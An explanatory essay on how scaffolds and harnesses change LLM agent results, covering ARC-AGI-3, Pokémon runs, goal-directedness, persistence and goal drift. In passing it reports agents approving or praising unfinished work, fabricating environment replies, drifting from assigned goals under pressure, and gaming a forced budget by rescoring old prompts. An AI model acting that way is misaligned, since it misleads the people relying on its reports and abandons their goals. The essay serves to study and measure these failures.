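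Most real tasks don't come already divided into steps. In the guest-list example, nobody could have listed the steps in advance, because the need to search the folders became clear only when the first command failed. The full position in Tower of Hanoi fits on one line, whereas the relevant state of a software project may be spread over hundreds of files. A program can easily check whether two replies propose the same move, but not whether two differently written patches do the same thing. Voting on single steps also doesn't help when a model stops before it has to.

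A model can sometimes do the splitting. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini break multiplication problems into simpler parts, vote on how to divide them, and vote again on the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is better evidence of the model's own ability. However, many textbooks explain how to divide up a multiplication, and the scaffold still prompted the model to look for two parts and a way to combine them.

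### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that a model is as accurate at the end of a task as at the beginning. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, they gave the models one word and asked for the running total. The models had the plan and all the information they needed. Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

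To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long history of correct answers almost perfectly but still did worse after wrong ones. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text treats a record full of mistakes as a sign that another mistake should follow.

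Reasoning seems to prevent this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have approached each turn afresh because the history left out their earlier reasoning. A scaffold can have a similar effect on other models. One of them performed better when the researchers showed it only the most recent turns. Voting helped much less than it did in Tower of Hanoi, perhaps because the replies tended to contain the same errors.

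Self-conditioning may also explain some failures of real agents. Sinha and colleagues read labeled failures on three benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning. These judgments are rough because it is often unclear which step of a real task was the first mistake. In SWE-agent, later edits were more likely to fail after a rejected edit, but harder bugs could produce the same pattern.

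These results suggest that reasoning training can provide some of the same benefit as a scaffold that splits up a task. When adding many numbers in one reply, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps if it had to answer directly, while R1 managed more than 100. R1's ability to carry out a known plan without mistakes helped it much less on METR's agent tasks, where it often had to recover from a failed plan.

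### Can a model learn what its scaffold does?

In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab argue that people underestimate language models and hold them back by using them badly. On this view, a good scaffold mostly brings out ability the model already has. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026) argues that a scaffold can also add something the model lacks.

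Its theoretical argument concerns finding a route through a network. Suppose a model can answer only whether a one-way street leads directly from one junction to another. A scaffold can start at junction A, ask about every other junction in turn, and list those that A leads to. It then does the same from each new junction on the list until the list stops growing. If Z is on the list, there is a route from A to Z. With *N* junctions, this takes at most *N*² questions.

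Without the scaffold, a model has to answer from the whole map. The paper proves that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, no transformer (the standard design for language models) with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can do this for every map, even with a short chain of thought. The conjecture, written NL ⊄ TC⁰, is that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve every problem that a machine with very little memory could solve by making lucky guesses. "Short" means proportional to the logarithm of the map's size. For a map of 1,000 junctions, which has a million possible streets, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. Reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens, so the theorem does not limit them in the same way.

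The experiments used very small transformers to write Dyck strings, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order, and to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. The researchers trained a model on correct solutions and put it in a search scaffold, and they called this combination the teacher. They then trained a second model, the student, on written records of the teacher's work and tested it alone.

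One scaffold backtracks. After each step, it estimates how likely the model is to finish correctly. If that chance has fallen from 80% to 20%, for example, it undoes the step with a probability of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The other scaffold is A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of positions and always explores the most promising one. The model narrows the search by choosing two moves to consider from each position.

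Students the same size as the teacher's model never caught up with these teachers, even with more examples, longer training or different kinds of record. Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest outperformed the backtracking teacher. None matched A*, but the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13. A same-size student did come close to a simpler teacher that deleted the last four brackets after a mistake, at least on familiar strings. In a separate 20-step arithmetic task, a model without a scaffold did as well as one with a scaffold once it had learned to write out 19 of the steps.

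The comparison was somewhat unfair to students of the backtracking teacher. In one version, the scaffold estimated the chance of success from a single trial completion when it produced the training records, but from 1,000 when the researchers measured the teacher's score. The students therefore learned from a noisier teacher than the one they were compared with. This doesn't explain the A* result, which had no such difference.

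So for a model of fixed size, the scaffold appears to add ability that training on the scaffold's records cannot fully replace. A larger model, or one that writes out more of its work, can learn much of that ability from those records. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on intermediate steps can matter even when a model can eventually do the task without them. For example, it is computationally hard to learn from answers alone whether a hidden selection of digits contains an odd number of ones. The paper proves that a simplified transformer can learn this by first writing out each intermediate result and then practicing with fewer and fewer of them. But in related experiments, models that had learned to skip the steps became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input.

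Practical agent skills may be easier to transfer than search. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, built a specialized scaffold for each of three kinds of task. While a model with 9 billion parameters worked in a minimal scaffold, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the specialized scaffold's guidance to correct its actions before they ran. The researchers then trained the smaller model on the corrected runs and tested it without any help:

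| Tasks | Untrained, minimal scaffold | Untrained, specialized scaffold | Trained, minimal scaffold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spreadsheets | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Everyday apps | 27% | 48% | 59% |
| Chemistry | 12% | 38% | 30% |

The trained model did better than its specialized scaffold on two of the three, with no increase in size. The scaffolds for those two mostly supplied procedures, such as inspecting a file before editing it and checking it after saving. The chemistry scaffold also supplied knowledge about reactions and software to check the answers, and training transferred less of that scaffold's benefit to the model.

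The source of the training data also mattered. On the chemistry tasks, the smaller model stayed at 12% when trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts but rose to 30% when trained on its own attempts with guided corrections. This suggests that it needed practice getting out of the situations it tended to get into.

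## Unfamiliar games: when the scaffold carries the knowledge

The latent agency argument assumes that a scaffold contains little of the skill a task requires, but the chemistry scaffold in Harness-Zero did not fit that assumption. Games are a good place to check how much a scaffold supplies, because a player has to see the board, remember earlier moves, work out what is going on and choose what to do, and a scaffold can do any of these.

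### Pokémon with and without a map

In spring 2025, viewers could watch live streams of Claude and Gemini playing early Pokémon games, in which the player explores towns and caves and fights battles. Gemini seemed far better. According to the LessWrong post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, it was well ahead after about 68,000 actions, while Claude had taken about 215,000. But the two scaffolds gave the models different things:

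| | Claude's scaffold | Gemini's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with a coordinate grid | Screenshot with more detailed text labels |
| Map | None | Minimap in text form |
| Finding a route | Tool that can reach points on the current screen | Second copy of Gemini that can plan a route halfway across the map |

Neither model was good at reading Pokémon screens, so the labels and minimap gave Gemini information that Claude had to get from the picture. Both models also found it very hard to walk around walls instead of into them. Gemini could leave this to the route planner, but Claude still had to find its own way whenever its destination was off the screen. The post concludes that the runs are not comparable. When asked why Gemini was doing better, its developer credited a ["better framework"](the same post).

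The developer also changed Gemini's scaffold during its first run. The project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), says these changes were meant to improve Gemini's general reasoning and gave no specific hints, except one telling Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. The page describes the second run as fully autonomous and says Claude's scaffold went through similar refinements before Claude's stream began. Even a general change can carry knowledge of the game, because the developer makes it after watching where the model gets stuck.

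Using a single scaffold can reduce these differences. *Research Notes*, an anonymous work, tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in a basic scaffold from Anthropic's David Hershey. It describes performance as highly dependent on the scaffold and tools, which make up for a model's lack of long-term context and "executive function".

Later models needed less of this help. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, but Claude didn't finish Pokémon Red until 2026, after more than a year of attempts with successive models. *On Getting Unstuck* (2026) partly credits tools, such as one for saving screenshots, but also describes steady gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision. GPT-5.6 Sol then beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, in a scaffold that relied on images alone, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*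 (2026). The models, scaffolds and games all changed between these runs, so we can't tell from them how much each improvement contributed. Pokémon is also famous, with many published walkthroughs, so a model may remember where to go next.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) avoids the walkthrough problem by using 135 newly invented games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that clicking a tile changes its color and that small patterned tiles indicate which of their neighbors should match a reference color.

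The score rewards finishing levels in few moves. If a typical successful first-time player needs *h* moves for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. An unfinished level scores zero, and the test stops an agent that uses five times the human number of moves. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

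Suppose an agent completes three of five levels, matching the human on the first and taking twice as many moves on the other two. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%. If a better scaffold removed the extra moves, the score would rise to 6/15, or 40%, although the agent would still be stuck on the fourth level. A large gain on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can solve many more levels.

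When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. The foundation excluded custom scaffolds from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the scaffold builder's. To illustrate the problem, it released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games using only human skill, by replaying moves people had made.

The foundation also hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on all 25. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. The foundation took this as clear evidence that such scaffolds do not carry over to unseen games, but neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the scaffold seems to have carried over to one and not the other. BP35 may simply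 have been too hard for Opus 4.6.

### A method or a memory

By the summer, models using several custom scaffolds had nearly perfect scores on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% in the official scaffold. Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result, which raised the total somewhat.

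Schema's basic method applies to many games, so it is quite different from a recording of the right moves. But people chose it for this kind of puzzle, and Schema's builders could study the public games before reporting a score on them.

OpenAI got a smaller improvement without adding a strategy. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes a long history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, saw "a potential parity issue" in using different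 settings for different companies' models. He considered it acceptable if testers report the settings and cost.

The foundation now reports two kinds of result. Its Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter uses the model company's own system for preserving reasoning and compacting the history. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

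| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Fable probably scored 97.7% with the Provider Adapter, though the results list does not include the scaffold used. Fable leads with the Standard scaffold, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so even the ranking depends on how the scaffold handles memory.

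The adapter contains no rules, maps or strategies for these games, and GPT-6 Astra was scored on games that are not public, so its 37-point gain is hard to attribute to a builder's knowledge of the task. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none. With the Standard scaffold, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The model could evidently play very well as long as the scaffold let it keep what it had worked out.

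Astra also came up with much of the method that Schema had prescribed. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes on the games in its own compact, code-like shorthand. In another scaffold, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving guards. These findings support the assumption that a scaffold can contain little skill at the task. They do not show that Astra's skill arose without agent training, and OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

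### Models that write their own scaffolds

If a model can write a good scaffold for itself, an outsider needs even less skill to turn it into an agent. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on the 25 public games. Lehmann works at Amazon and TU Dresden, although he did this study outside Amazon, and Vahdati works at Universität Hannover. They used seven models, two of them at two reasoning settings, and had each of the nine combinations build three separate scaffolds:

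1. The model starts with documentation and basic software for connecting to the game, and writes a complete scaffold with the help of a fixed coding agent.
2. The same model plays five development games in that scaffold.
3. It receives the code, scores, costs and records of play, and revises the scaffold.
4. It plays the five games again and makes a second revision.
5. The researchers test all three versions on the five development games and on 20 others that never influenced the revisions.

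The 27 scaffolds each had three versions, and every version played 25 games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations. Before any revision, the average score was 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the held-out games. Two revisions added 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35, so on average the revisions may have helped a fair amount or not at all. Fifteen scaffolds improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse.

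Some of the individual changes were large. One GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold improved from 20.4 to 53.6 on the held-out games. Another fell from 44.0 to 22.0 after Sol replaced a connected series of calls with separate ones and a limited memory. The revision cut the cost from $31 to $7 per game, but it seems to have recreated the problem that OpenAI found in the official scaffold.

The models could have kept an earlier version but never did. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that choosing whichever version scored best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. *Self-Harness* (2026) included such a check, accepting a model's edits only after evaluating them, and reported improvements for all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

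Writing the scaffolds cost at least $1,352 in total, or about $50 for each scaffold and its two revisions, though playing the games cost far more. First versions scored from 0 to 97 on the held-out games. GPT-6 Astra's final scaffolds scored between 92.6 and 97.6, but Astra does about as well with the simple Provider Adapter, so its own scaffolds may have added little.

Lehmann and Vahdati also swapped some scaffolds between models. Sol's scaffolds did not help the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which suggests those models could not play well even with better software. Claude Sonnet 5's scaffolds kept Sol near zero, so a bad enough scaffold can hide a strong model's ability.

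Some models did much better with scaffolds that people helped design. With Tycho, an earlier scaffold by Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on every public game, compared with an average of 40 on the 20 held-out games with scaffolds it wrote itself. But Tycho's developers used all the public games to choose its final design, so its 100 is not a held-out score.

### Testing a scaffold on new tasks

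The same design can test any scaffold. Researchers build it on one set of tasks, freeze it, and compare it with a simple baseline on another set, using the same model. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between the two gains the adaptation gap:

gap = (gain on development tasks) − (gain on new tasks)

Their gap was 5.62 points (8.42 − 2.80), with an interval of 1.78 to 9.77. If a gain disappears on new tasks, the builder, whether a person or a model, probably put knowledge of the original tasks into the scaffold. Luck can also produce a gap, especially when the builder tries many versions and keeps the best-scoring one. A gain can also disappear because the new tasks are too hard for the model in any scaffold, as may have happened with BP35.

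Coding scaffolds have done somewhat better on this test. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes software that automatically improved a simple scaffold running GPT-5.4. The researchers then froze the scaffold and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the 50 tasks used to develop the scaffold, and from 70.2% to 73.6% on 450 new ones. The gain on the new tasks was less than half as large, but the 8-point gain on the development tasks amounts to only four tasks. The smaller gain is more informative because the scaffold had been developed with neither those tasks nor that model.

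Competitions offer a stricter test because entrants can't see the games that determine their score. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 competition found results on the public games a poor guide to the leaderboard, and got the best score after turning off all the scaffold's extra components. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on that leaderboard with an open-weight Qwen model. The agents tested ideas with short series of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. This is good evidence that a scaffolded open-weight model can handle new games, but it doesn't show that the scaffold alone was responsible, because Frieder also trained the system on records of agents at work.

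Passing the test does not prove that the ability was in the model. A scaffold that tells a model to write a game's rules as a program could help with many new grid games, even though the builder supplied the method. Trying the scaffold on a different kind of task would show how general that method is. Most specialist scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard lack such a test because they appear on only one benchmark. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) comes closer. Its scaffolds evolved on one set of programming exercises and remained useful on bug-fixing benchmarks, although both kinds of task involve writing code.

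## Competence, goal pursuit and persistence measured separately

A scaffold can raise a score by supplying a skill, by keeping the model on its goal, or by preventing it from stopping too soon. In the last two cases the model may already have had the skill, but the final score looks the same in all three.

Competence is simpler to measure than goal-directedness or persistence, because researchers only have to count how often the model succeeds at each separate step. Goal-directedness is harder because it depends on what the model could have achieved by using all of its ability.

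### From the parts to the whole

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the agent's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best average result an agent with the same abilities could get. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

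Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random choices give an average height of 15 cm (all these figures are invented). One model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm but builds towers of 17 cm. It gains 2 of the 3 cm it could gain over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. Another model measures badly and could reach only 16 cm. It builds towers of 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1 even though its towers are shorter.

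Nobody can observe *R*\* directly, so Everitt and colleagues simulated it. They first asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. The simulation then took the blocks from the tower task, added errors drawn from that record to their true heights, and chose the two that seemed tallest.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and measurements had a typical error of 10%. The models could measure as many times as they liked, and averaging four measurements halves the error. In a second task, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, they also had to build those towers while the environment sometimes replaced an action with a random one or inserted irrelevant text. The fourth task combined all of this with noisy measurements.

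Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but both seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead with a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" recovered only part of the loss.

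To check whether a longer conversation made the models less accurate, the researchers also led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time without clearing the history. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves. The step-by-step instructions also amount to a very simple scaffold. Telling the models which block to measure next brought out ability that they had left unused.

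The method works only if the model understands how the steps fit together, because otherwise poor planning looks like low goal-directedness. The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always understood, although they needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that an agent may fail constantly just because it lacks the ability, and therefore tests ability first. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, as R1 did in METR's tests.

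### Where runs stop

The models in the block tasks fell short largely because they stopped measuring too soon, which is a failure of persistence. A more direct measure of persistence is how much of its budget an agent uses and how much progress each extra unit brings.

Many agents leave most of their budget unused. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that on the benchmark AutoLab, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, after using a median of 32% of the budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped at 21%, while some other models used all of it. Agents tended to stop once they had submitted something. Among comparable runs, they were more likely to stop soon after an improvement, and each doubling of the time since the last one cut the odds of stopping by 35% to 41%, so they had not necessarily run out of ideas.

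Fulcrum's *Agents are under-elicited*, published in June 2026, tested whether a scaffold could change this. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would get a smaller model to write poems that scored well with a judge, which was another model with a hidden list of criteria. Each poem the judge scored used up one "label" from a fixed budget. Opus could revise its prompt and request more scores until it ran out of labels or chose to submit. Fulcrum then tested the submitted prompt on new topics. On the scale from Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, 0 is the score of poems the smaller model writes without guidance, and 1 is its score when it can see the criteria.

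Fulcrum made two changes. It added a note to the prompt that near-perfect scores were possible, with general advice on testing different ideas. It also introduced handoffs. Whenever the agent submitted, the scaffold shut it down and started a fresh copy, which received the saved prompt, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier results. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the averages were:

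| | Ordinary agent | Prompt and handoffs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labels used | 2,600 | 9,800 |
| Last score during the run | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Final score on new topics | 0.47 | 0.85 |

Fulcrum divides the improvement during the run into two gaps. The efficiency gap is the difference between the agents after the same number of labels. The propensity gap is what the improved agent gained by continuing after the ordinary one stopped. If the improved agent had reached 0.60 after 2,600 labels (an invented figure), the efficiency gap would be 0.14 and the propensity gap 0.11, which add up to the full difference of 0.25.

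Dividing each agent's score by the number of labels it used would misrepresent how efficiently it learns. The ordinary agent gained about 0.18 per thousand labels and the improved one only 0.07, even though Fulcrum found that the improved agent learned faster from each label. Later labels bring smaller gains, so an agent that continues for longer has a lower average gain per label.

The prompt mostly affected efficiency. With 10,000 labels, agents that had only the new prompt stopped earlier than ordinary ones but scored higher. With 1,000 labels, the note that high scores were possible was enough on its own to raise GPT-5.5's score from 0.13 to 0.41. This note contained information about the task, although Fulcrum calls its prompts general. Fulcrum had designed the test, so it knew that a near-perfect score was possible, but someone with an unsolved research problem usually can't promise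 this.

Forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When Fulcrum told agents that they had to use 95% of their labels before the final test, they used up the rest by rescoring earlier prompts. In another version, the scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually replied that it had nothing left to try, usually with more than half of its labels unused. Handoffs worked much better, perhaps because a fresh copy started without a long record of failed attempts.

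Handoffs also helped when agents were already using nearly all their labels. Fulcrum told each of five successive copies of the agent that it had 200 labels, instead of giving one agent 1,000. Scores rose with the same total number of labels, which looks like a gain in efficiency. But the agents also wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens, and progress per token hardly changed, so the gain came from persistence when measured in tokens. The boundary between the two gaps therefore depends on whether researchers count labels or tokens.

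This evidence all comes from one kind of task, mostly with one model, but it shows that quick learning and persistence don't always occur together. In Fulcrum's earlier tests, Claude Fable 5 beat every other model when labels were scarce, but it did not improve with the largest budget and finished at about the level of Opus 4.6.

Stopping early can also be sensible. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ended a run as soon as the model predicted failure. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A larger budget does not always help, either. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn what a model could do into a cheap, reusable product, and 21 of 60 runs hit a limit of 5 million tokens. Some improved a great deal when repeated without the limit, but overall the products still fell short of the model.

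### Holding on to a goal

An agent can use its whole budget and still gradually shift to a different goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent to maximize profits or to minimize emissions, then tested it with emails and news articles that encouraged the opposite. The best agent, a scaffolded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent.

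Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

If 80% of the money is in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones, drift is 0.2. Over 30 steps, drift stayed close to zero for every model except the older GPT-4o-mini.

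The result changed when the newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Models similarly make more errors after a history full of errors. The result also suggests a risk in handoffs, because a fresh copy could inherit a mistaken goal from its predecessor's summary.

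Some apparent drift may be a misunderstanding. In a longer test, the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximizing profits. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, many models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. But in a related test, GPT-5-mini struggled when the instructions did not explicitly include the stocks it already held, and followed them consistently when they did. Drift can also reflect a model's values rather than weakness or confusion. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with values the model otherwise favored.

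### An adviser who only asks questions

A well-placed question might be enough to make a model use knowledge it already has. Vrabac, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Socrates* on five machine-learning competitions. A "Scientist" agent running on Claude Haiku planned and ran experiments. A second agent, called Socrates, read each plan and asked questions about it, and the Scientist could proceed only once Socrates was satisfied. Socrates had no tools, and its instructions barred it from stating facts, suggesting methods or giving orders.

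For comparison, the Scientist also worked alone, and with a partner that offered only general encouragement such as "please continue to iterate and improve". Each run lasted up to six hours. The last column of this table shows how much of the gain over working alone the encouraged agent also achieved:

| Competition | Alone | Encouraged | Questioned | Share of gain from encouragement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
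| Icebergs in radar images | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.229 | 15% |
| RNA degradation | 0.389 | 0.308 | 0.294 | 85% |
| Ventilator pressure | 1.534 | 0.815 | 0.853 | 106% |
| Contact in football | 0.198 | 0.537 | 0.584 | 88% |
| Smartphone location | 6.285 | 5.993 | 5.984 | 97% |

Lower scores are better on every task except football. The questioned agent beat the lone agent on all five tasks and had the best score of the three agents on four of them. Vrabac and colleagues report an average improvement of 55.9%, but the gain on football was 195%, and the average gain on the other four tasks was 21%.

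They conclude that the main problem is "knowledge activation", meaning the model has the relevant knowledge but does not draw on it when making a decision. But on four of the five tasks, the encouraged agent got at least 85% of the questioned agent's gain without any useful questions, so much of the benefit may have come from having a second agent that kept the work going. Most of the scores also come from single runs. When the researchers repeated the lone agent's smartphone run ten times, its error averaged 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.63. They describe the questioned agent's 3.47 as more than one standard deviation better, but that would require an error below 3.44.

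The questions clearly helped in some cases. On the RNA task, the Scientist noticed that its model did much worse on new data than on its training data, and proposed switching to another method. Socrates asked what was causing the difference. The Scientist investigated and found that 512 of its 963 input variables contributed nothing. But the questions could also carry information, because Socrates remembered earlier sessions and the Scientist did not. Socrates could mention a past failure and ask why the new attempt would be different. So the improvement may not have come entirely from what the Scientist already knew.

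### Scaffolds for work that takes hours

Engineers who build scaffolds for long projects encounter these failures. In March 2026, Anthropic described how one of its engineers got Claude to build whole applications from a request of a few sentences. An earlier scaffold used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summarizing the history did not stop this "context anxiety", so the scaffold regularly cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written notes.

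The new scaffold had three agents. A planner expanded the request into a detailed specification. A generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Because the generator tended to praise its own mediocre work, a separate evaluator clicked through the running application and reported faults. At first, the evaluator was also too lenient. It would find a real fault, then conclude that it was minor after all and approve the work. The engineer had to rewrite the evaluator's instructions several times.

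The engineer asked a single agent and the full scaffold, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game did not respond to the controls. The scaffold's version was playable but cost more than 20 times as much.

Newer models made parts of the scaffold unnecessary:

| Part | Problem it addressed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
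| Fresh contexts | Stopping as the context filled up | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Losing coherence on a large project | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | Attempting too small a project | Kept |
| Evaluator | Approving unfinished work | Kept, but needed only on harder work |

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the fresh contexts had become "dead weight". After the engineer removed the sprints, Opus 4.6 worked coherently on a music program for over two hours, but the evaluator still found that audio recording was just a button that did nothing. The parts that kept the model working were no longer needed, while those that set the goal and checked whether the agent had reached it were still useful. This is one engineer's judgment from a few projects, and the newer models may have improved because of agent training.

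Differences between the tasks probably explain why Anthropic could drop fresh contexts with Opus 4.5 even though they helped Opus 4.6 so much in Fulcrum's experiment. An agent can see from a detailed specification what is still missing, but writing poems from a prompt has no clear end, so the agent has to decide for itself when further work is worthwhile. Persistence on one kind of long task may not carry over to another.

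### Three failures with the same score

Suppose three agents can all do every step of a task but end with the same low score. One stops early, one repeats itself and one works hard on the wrong goal. A fourth gets that score because it can't do the steps. The measurements would look like this:

| Agent | Separate steps | Budget used | Progress toward the real goal | Result compared with ability |
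|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | Good | Little | Still rising at the end | Low |
| Repeats itself | Good | Most | Flat | Low |
| Pursues the wrong goal | Good | Most | Flat or falling | Low |
| Lacks the ability | Poor | Any amount | Flat | As expected |

Only the fourth agent can be identified from the ratio in the last column. Among the first three, budget use identifies the one that stops early. The other two are harder to tell apart, and both appeared in the Socrates experiment.

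On the iceberg task, the lone Scientist stopped improving after its fourth experiment but went on to run 16, of which 12 were variations on the same method. It was very persistent if measured only by how much of its budget it used, but not under the definition used here, which requires useful progress. It might also have lacked competence, if it had no better idea, but this is less likely because the same model tried several other methods when questioned.

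On the ventilator task, the lone Scientist had to predict air pressure and gave its model the previous correct pressure as an input, which was available during practice but not in the final test. The error fell to 0.008 in practice but was 1.534 in the final test. The agent's own scores would have suggested excellent progress, and its reliance on the missing input became apparent only in a test it did not control.

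Even then, it is unclear whether the model failed to recognize the mistake or could have recognized it but never checked. Researchers could show the model its own code in a separate conversation and ask whether any input would be missing in the final test. If it reliably found the fault, the original failure would be a failure of goal pursuit. But the model could also learn where to look from such a specific question, so a correct answer might make it seem more competent than it is.

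These failures also differ in how easily a scaffold can fix them. Ordinary code can restart an agent that stops early or interrupt one that repeats itself. As *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, goal drift is harder to catch because it develops through steps that each look reasonable. Correcting it requires a way to check whether the work still serves the goal, such as a person, a reliable test or another capable model.

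## Scaffolds built by outsiders around API and open-weight models

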